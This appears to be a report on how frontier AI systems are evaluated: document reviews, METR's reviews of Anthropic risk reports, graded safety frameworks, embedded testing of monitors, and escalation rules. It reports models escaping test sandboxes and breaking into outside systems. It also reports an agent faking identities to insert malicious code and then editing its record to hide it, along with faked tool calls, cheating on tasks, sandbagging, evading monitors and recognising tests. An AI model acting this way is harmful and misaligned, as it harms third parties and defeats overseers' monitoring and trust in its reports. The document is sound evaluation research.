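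In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and their absence from its reasoning is then weak evidence about its goals. A reviewer who could only read the documents would have had no way to discover the problem, since Anthropic itself seems not to have known about it.

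Other answers remained hard to check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had completed only one such interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on METR's own collection of bad model behaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

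Two further reviews, both by METR, concern Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, took about three weeks from the first draft METR received to the final text. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) followed in May and deals with the danger that a model could take over scientific research and development, starting with research on AI. The table counts the verdicts on individual claims in all three reviews.

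| Review | Claims graded | Agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed | Claims with significant flaws in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

METR did not disagree with any of the 36 claims, but it found significant flaws in the reasoning for 13 of them. The claims differ between the reviews, so the rising share of flawed arguments may not be a real trend. The high rate of agreement is partly a product of the reviews themselves, because the verdicts apply to reports that Anthropic had revised, or was about to revise, in response to METR's comments. In the pilot, an earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one listed three significant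 and nine minor issues.

### Where the evaluators and Anthropic disagreed

In March, METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the assessment's artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how such recognition changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. Anthropic relied on the same assessment in its arguments about three of eight routes to sabotage, so METR only "mostly agreed" with its conclusions about those three.

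Some of METR's doubts came from its own earlier tests. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is rough because METR had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. Preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when it worked without written reasoning, and METR thought that Opus 4.6 probably could too. METR had not collected this evidence for the review, but a reviewer without it would have had fewer reasons to question Anthropic's argument.

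Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

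The longest-running dispute concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic used it as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to the tools around the model. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. But at first, three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

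In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, and worried that being singled out might have put pressure on them. For the May review, METR received more details and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original May review, but dropped it in a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR, an experienced reviewer, had repeated the developer's mistake and found it only when it received more information.

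A deeper flaw was that the survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR also objected that the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees towards low estimates, and recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%. A reader could find these flaws in the questionnaire without access to the model.

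### When the conclusion was right but the evidence was not enough

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said the evidence in the company's report was inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own test results and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In March, it had already said that the model's weeks of public use without major incidents made it more confident.

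Some of this support was available only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer deciding before the launch could have used earlier tests of the model, but not months of uneventful public use. Uneventful use is also better evidence about some dangers than others. If a model could replace a team of researchers, somebody would probably have noticed, but a model that would sabotage something only when a rare opportunity arose could look harmless for months.

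The pilot came closest to confirming a claim from documents. METR agreed with the claim based on the evidence and reasoning in Anthropic's report and its private supplements, though METR's earlier measurements of the models also informed its view. METR thought that Anthropic had overstated some of the evidence about the model's goals, but because Opus 4 had limited abilities, it did not think that this gap in the evidence led to a significant risk of sabotage. As models improve, reviewers will be less able to cite limited abilities as a reason to stop at a document review.

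METR's later work dealt with more capable models, including a November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public and private versions of the risk report, along with other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. Someone with only the public version would have been unlikely to reach that judgement.

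Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the March and May reviews. METR reported that this process led it to reword one minor issue in March and change nothing in May. METR was also free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. According to CNA, the evaluators who began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Wider access can also make conclusions firmer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that such access at four companies let METR state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

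### Grading safety policies from their text

While the DeepMind and Anthropic reviews dealt with claims about particular models, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies promise to do about catastrophic risk in general. A safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting such risks. The researchers were mainly from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management. They adapted established practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 criteria, and used these criteria to assess the frameworks of twelve companies.

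This produced 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, the graders' reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disputes a score can check it against the policy. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a July 2025 edition of the same grading used 0% for a framework that did not mention a practice and 100% for exemplary treatment. The criteria carry different weights, so a company's total depends partly on which practices the graders consider most important.

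In the December edition, Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The graders also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | What a framework should cover | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
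| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and proof that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Known dangers, and the search for unknown ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where the median company could improve a lot by copying promises that other companies have already made. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. The low ceiling for risk analysis is consistent with that explanation.

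Weak risk analysis also makes it harder to review a particular model later. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company has not defined acceptable risk, a reviewer cannot determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A reviewer can tell from the text alone that a company that promises only to consider a pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses.

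The text gives much less information about what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect actual practice, that they graded the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that the scoring involves judgement. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, so a typical framework does not commit the company to such a post, but the company might still have one. Another company might promise to appoint an executive and then ignore their advice.

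DeepMind responded to the July edition by saying that it left out some of the company's safety efforts. This objection is fair if the score is read as a measure of safety, but weaker if the score measures what outsiders can hold the company to. Scores can also change quickly. DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025. Either a better policy document or a real improvement in Meta's practice could produce such a change, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

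### Confirming, narrowing and rejecting

The reviews most often narrowed a claim. The table compares what the reviewers could settle with what they had to leave open.

| Review | Contact with the developer | What the reviewers settled | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | A clarification at the start and comments on a draft | Key terms lacked definitions, and the tests supported mainly narrow claims | Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm in use |
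| Anthropic's risk reports | Weeks of questions and answers, with private documents | Several arguments were weaker than Anthropic had presented them, and a survey summary was inaccurate | Whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals |
| Twelve safety frameworks | None needed, since the text itself was the subject | What each company had committed itself to in writing | Whether the companies kept or exceeded those commitments |

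DeepMind claimed that its model could not cause severe harm. On review, this was narrowed to a claim that the model had not reliably shown certain abilities on certain tasks. Anthropic stated that no participant in its survey believed the model met the threshold. This was narrowed to a statement that 15 of 16 participants, some of them after a follow-up, had put the chance that it did below 50%.

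Reviewers rarely rejected a claim outright. The clearest case of rejection is the summary of that survey, which METR could show was inaccurate because Anthropic had told it about the missing answer. A developer that has evidence against a claim about its model has little reason to make the claim. Reviewers rejected arguments far more readily. The DeepMind team considered the safety case unfit to support a deployment decision, and METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, even though it believed the conclusion.

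METR was the only reviewer to confirm broad claims about a model's risk, and it had private documents, its own earlier test results and, for Opus 4.6, a record of public use. The DeepMind team had none of these and confirmed no comparable claims. Their aims may explain part of the difference, since the DeepMind team was trying to defeat the case while METR was asking whether it agreed. The three kinds of review are not fully independent, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both the DeepMind review and the framework grading.

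The reviews give some support to Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people. Correspondence with METR revealed both Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure and its miscounted survey response. The DeepMind reviewers had no such correspondence and had to write their own definition of severe harm, which DeepMind could have supplied by email.

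## What testing and direct access add, and what they miss

A reviewer who sends questions to a developer depends on someone at the company knowing the answer. Evaluators in the deeper tiers can look for the answer themselves, by testing the system or by working inside the company.

Testers can also choose what to ask. If the supplier of the bank's chatbot never tried it in Portuguese, a tester can do so. If one answer looks odd, the tester can try twenty variations the same afternoon, while someone reading the documents has to hope the original team did. The tester also sees the system as it runs today, which may no longer match the engineering diagrams.

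### Evidence from inside a company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe three sources of evidence for embedded assessments: infrastructure, staff and documents.

| Source | Examples | What evaluators gain | Costs and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Monitoring systems, unreleased models, sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) | A direct test of the safeguards, including how they work together | Exposure of trade secrets, false alarms, disruption of live work |
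| Staff | Interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings | Knowledge that nobody has written down, and a check on official accounts | Staff time, self-censorship, disclosure of unrelated secrets |
| Documents | Logs, incident reports, safety cases, board minutes | A check on the developer's claims, and clues about what to test | Legal exposure, slow preparation |

Evaluators can use documents to check whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. For example, a company may report that its monitors catch most bad behaviour, but the transcripts may show that its testers tried only weak attacks. Records of past failures also help evaluators choose which systems to attack and which staff to interview.

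A document review can burden the developer even when it takes the evaluator little effort. A court may order the disclosure of records that a company has shared with outsiders. In one case, a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Lawyers and other staff may also have to remove personal data and irrelevant secrets from each file, which can delay the evaluation.

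Charnock and colleagues think no single source is likely to be enough, and that most embedded assessments will need all three. Timing also affects the quality of the evidence. A company that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results, and a company that knows the date of an inspection can tidy up beforehand. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, like that of the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. They also suggest that evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings, because a long stay could make evaluators less independent.

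### Weaknesses in monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him access to internal systems and to staff who could answer questions. METR (2026) reported that he found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6.

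METR had also reviewed that risk report in March, using documents and correspondence, and had mostly agreed with it. The direct work therefore revealed more weaknesses but did not overturn the main conclusion.

A careful reader of the risk report could probably have suspected some of these weaknesses. Rein thought many were easy to guess, but many others were far from obvious without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reader with the source code might have found some of the harder ones too. Nobody can say how many without a comparison in which a second team works from the documents alone.

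METR and Redwood Research ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, with one researcher each. They too found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring through direct testing, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The two groups published only a broad summary of their 61-page report, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's internal documents would have revealed the same problems.

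### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of internal models in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate them. The models escaped through a flaw in a supporting service, evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read the models' chain of thought did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. A careful reader could have discovered this gap by asking which activities the percentage left out, provided the answer was accurate. However, a reader could have found the flaw in the sandbox only if someone had already recorded it or if the file included the relevant code, and it is not publicly known whether such records existed.

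Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Misconfigured test machines had given the models live internet access, and Anthropic did not notice the incidents at first. In August, news reports described a similar case at Meta, where a model reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems.

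A plan that described these environments as isolated would have misled its readers. Configuration files or network logs might have revealed the error, but there is no way to know whether a reviewer would have received them or noticed the problem. Someone at the test machine could have checked the isolation by trying to open an outside web page.

METR and Redwood also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two, but they found limitations in the material they first received and asked for more transcripts and an explanation of how OpenAI had compiled the data. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis.

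Much of this investigation was reading, because the evaluators could not question the model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The records were also unreliable. METR and Redwood estimated that the transcripts omitted about 10% of the agents' activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found techniques for faking tool calls, which made the recorded commands differ from what the agents had done. A log is usually stronger evidence than a company's summary, but it is weaker evidence if the system under investigation can alter it.

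These incidents also show that testing carries a risk that document review does not. A tester who gives a model tools and a difficult target to measure its hacking skills can accidentally cause an attack on another company, so the deepest tier needs its own safeguards.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that same month, while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents practise hacking. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

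In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the change and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. AISI learned of the problem on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

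A careful reader of the test plan could have seen that the agents had open internet access, that nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and that no system monitored the test as it ran. From dated approvals, the reader might also have learned that AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and not reconsidered it quickly enough for stronger ones. Checking the prompt against the intended solution might have caught a mistake that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits.

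A reviewer would have been much less likely to predict the deception. AISI had not expected behaviour of this extent and severity, and some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. But a reviewer could have recommended tighter limits on internet access without predicting the deception. Reviewers can sometimes identify a missing safeguard from documents without knowing exactly what it will have to stop.

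### What a clean test leaves open

If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can do so under those conditions. A failed attempt proves much less, because the testers' elicitation may have been poor. AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, before February 2025, that it was still a long way from claiming that its elicitation came close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. Expert testing was so labour-intensive that AISI usually tested each scenario only once.

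A few runs can miss a rare behaviour. In the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. If that were its true rate, an evaluator who ran the same challenge ten times would have a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, ten clean runs rule out only rates above about 26%, while a hundred would rule out rates above about 3%.

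These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the model will face similar conditions in use. Neither assumption quite holds for AISI's data. Some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and the public versions of the models have safeguards that AISI had switched off. More runs also cannot show what would happen with a method that nobody tried.

The strength of the attack can change a result just as much. Anthropic tested its training monitors on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The monitors reliably detected about 90% of them. Anthropic then let a model read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks. About 40% of the hacks tested this way fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard on the monitor, so neither figure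 is simply the monitor's true accuracy. But the first test alone would not have shown how much better an adaptive attacker could do.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A test of a model's behaviour is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned the possibility of being under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions may underestimate how often this happens.

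Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. AISI could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. An agent that thinks its victims are imaginary may do things it would refuse to do to real people. The attempted attack shows that Mythos 5 could deceive outsiders to complete a task, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would do so knowing they were real.

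Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes low scores harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when researchers prompted it to, and could evade monitors designed to detect this. Because the researchers asked for the behaviour, the result doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag unprompted. But after such a finding, an evaluator can no longer treat the absence of warnings from the monitors as good evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

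Evaluators with direct access can test versions from earlier in a model's training, as Anthropic's staff said they had done with Claude 4. The chain of thought in those versions may show signs of scheming that the final version has learned to leave out. Comparing versions provides evidence that tests of the released model cannot, but it does not guarantee that evaluators will detect scheming.

The choice of test also affects what evaluators find. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", but the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who ran only the alignment evaluations could have cleared a model they would have rejected after running the simulation.

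Good behaviour in tests can have more than one explanation. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it saw the model cheat, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious ones. METR might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether such a model has improved or is hiding its faults, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

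### Three estimates for one model

Evaluators also have to decide how to score what they see. METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much can depend on this decision. It used a measure called the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Sol often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

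| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten difficult tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator excludes the four tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

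Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model can do the work as intended, which matters to a company that wants to use it. But this rule can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can reach the required result by any means. This is closer to a security team's concern, but a loophole in a test may not exist in the outside world. Leaving out the cheated attempts avoids choosing between the two, but in Sol's case it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

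METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR had run the model itself, but the results were so ambiguous that it relied partly on evidence a document reviewer could also have used.

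These estimates also depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, which is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's horizons to allow for this uncertainty. Including people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend may therefore be more trustworthy than the horizon of a particular model, but someone deciding whether that model has crossed a threshold needs the model's own horizon.

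METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Open-ended tasks cover abilities that automatically scored tests leave out, but the results depend on human judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

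Evaluators with more access still need to use judgement. For its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's team disagreed on some points, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

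### Whether the last tier can serve as the truth

Full adversarial testing is the obvious benchmark for measuring how often document reviews are wrong, but it can mislead because its results can depend on how the testers score cheating. Suppose a reviewer had concluded from OpenAI's documents that Sol's time horizon was under 40 hours, a normal working week. The reviewer would have been right according to METR's estimate of 11.3 hours, but wrong according to the estimate of 71 hours, which scored cheating differently.

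A test that finds a danger is stronger evidence than one that finds none, because the testers may have missed something. If testers find dangers in systems that document reviewers had cleared, the number they find is therefore the minimum that the reviewers missed.

Suppose reviewers clear 50 systems based on their documents, and testers then find a serious danger in four of them. The rate of false clearance appears to be 8%. But if testers detect only 80% of such dangers, the best estimate is five dangerous systems, or 10%. The true rate could be higher if testers tend to miss the same dangers as document reviewers.

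Evaluators would have to measure the 80% in this example. One way is to plant flaws and count how many the testers catch, as with the chatbot secretly trained to help criminals. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure for a kind of danger that nobody has seen before.

The conditions that Brundage and colleagues want attached to every finding therefore matter at the last tier too. For the bank's chatbot, a clean result might read "Three specialists working in English, with the safeguards off, produced no working attack code in four weeks." A later reviewer could then see what to try next.

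## Rules that developers and researchers use to escalate

Expert testers can spend weeks on only a few systems, so developers and researchers have written rules for choosing which ones. Most of these rules start with a quick test of the system, not a document. Evaluators who want to start with a document review can reuse much of these rules, but have to change what triggers the next step.

### Benchmarks first, then experts

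An early escalation rule comes from *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, a 2024 paper by Anthony Barrett and colleagues on identifying models that could help someone prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Open benchmarks, whose questions and answers are published, cost little to run, but they measure the danger only roughly because their makers have to leave out details that would help an attacker. In a closed red-team evaluation, experts question the model in private and can use those details, which gives more accurate results but costs much more. Barrett and colleagues recommended running benchmarks often during development and calling in the experts when a model scores high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) repeated this advice for organisations deciding how much risk to accept.

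The rule works only if the benchmark predicts what the experts would find. The 2024 paper therefore proposed putting a range of models through both kinds of evaluation and measuring how closely the two sets of scores correlate. The team expected a substantial correlation, which would justify using the benchmark as a quick first measure.

A correlation between benchmark scores and expert judgments does not by itself show where to set the trigger. Suppose researchers evaluate 20 models with both the benchmark and the experts, and the experts judge five of them dangerous. Those five scored 62%, 71%, 75%, 81% and 88% on the benchmark. A trigger at 70% would send four of them to the experts and miss one. A trigger at 60% would catch all five, but might also send six harmless models to the experts.

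Since 2024, many benchmarks have become saturated, meaning the leading models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly or very highly saturated. If every new frontier model scores above 90%, a trigger at 70% sends them all to the experts, and the benchmark saves no labour. If the developer raises the trigger to 93%, a model that scores 94% goes to the experts and one that scores 92% does not, although the difference may be due to chance. A benchmark that separated models scoring 30% from models scoring 80% may not rank models that all score about 93%, so the old correlation is little help here.

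A saturated benchmark can still identify weak models. If a small model scores 35% on a test that the leading models nearly always pass, experts can probably spend their time on other models. This assumes that the testers elicited the model's best performance and that the model did not deliberately underperform. The assumption matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on such tests for major release decisions.

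Raman and colleagues also suggest that, when a result is close to the threshold, a developer can compare the threshold with either the average result or the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points in beginners' success rate, and a model raises the rate by 12 points, with an interval of 3 to 21. The average is below the threshold but the upper end is above it, so Raman and colleagues would call for more testing with a larger sample. They also recommend a margin of safety, especially for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the developer plans to publish, since the developer cannot withdraw them later. For such models, they suggest a threshold halfway to human expert level.

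### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows a similar sequence. Staff first run "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of proxies for dangerous abilities. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose beforehand to signal that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff then compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which can include adversarial testing by experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

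OpenAI therefore already has a document review, but it comes after the tests that take little effort to run. The group considers both the score and how sound the tests were. If the score is high, the group can skip further tests of the model's abilities, accept that the model may be dangerous, and go straight to the safeguards, which then need testing.

OpenAI has also written a version of its rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI and a Californian law. In it, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It adds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but passing them does not prove that a model has it.

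A tiered evaluation can restrict a system while the deeper tier examines it, much as OpenAI restricted its Astra model during further evaluations. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, applied its strictest security rules to work on the model, and paused work that did not yet meet those rules. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. By then the precautions had been in place for over three weeks.

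Google DeepMind also begins with tests. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Each level has an "alert threshold", meant to warn that a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. If a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

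Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. Its 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective computing power, which also reflects better training methods, was at least four times that of the last model assessed, or if six months of improvements to a model had accumulated. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports and published plans for its safety work. An outside reviewer can begin with the risk report, so Anthropic's procedure is probably the closest of these to a review that starts from documents.

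The newer procedure relies heavily on judgement, as METR's doubts about the mid-July models showed. The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Development could therefore continue even if a deeper evaluation found a serious danger.

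### Triggers based on events

For developers that want to follow the EU code, METR wrote a model policy for an imaginary company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template to adapt, not the code itself. It links each level of evaluation to events in a model's life:

| Event | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Effective computing power doubles | Lighter-touch |
| A stage of post-training ends | Lighter-touch |
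| New teams are about to get access, or the model is about to get new tools | Lighter-touch |
| The model shows new abilities on benchmarks | Lighter-touch |
| The developer is about to put the model on the market | Full |
| The model's abilities, tendencies, settings or possible uses change materially | Full |
| An assumption behind the last risk decision changes | Full |

A lighter-touch evaluation may be fully automated, and it may reveal the material change that triggers a full evaluation. These triggers suit a document-review tier better than benchmark scores do, because a reviewer can find many of the triggering events in dated records without running the model.

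METR's template also includes a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. To use lighter tests and less outside evaluation for a given risk, the developer must find no new ways for the model to cause severe harm, no higher scores on light benchmarks beyond a negligible margin of error, and no other change likely to increase the risk materially. A newly released model can be used for comparison only if it has been through the full process itself, which helps to stop small changes from adding up unnoticed. For example, if the permitted margin is one point and each update adds one point, every update would qualify when compared with the one before, but the second would already fail when compared with the original model.

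OpenAI has since moved closer to requiring documents first. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before outside release. Under these rules, OpenAI still evaluates the model and its safeguards at every stage, however good the documents are, whereas a tiered evaluation that starts with a document review can end there if the file is good enough.

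### When a document review should escalate

Existing rules suggest six reasons to move a case on from a document review:

| Reason | What the reviewer finds | A similar rule in use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A false claim could lead to many deaths or very large losses | OpenAI's framework for the EU code covers risks of over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Behaviour | Only the system's behaviour can settle the claim, and the file has no adequate test of it | OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release |
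| Missing or contradictory evidence | A key detail is absent, or two records disagree | Raman and colleagues want more data if the uncertainty range includes the threshold |
| Unresolved defeater | A specific doubt remains after the developer has answered questions | OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out |
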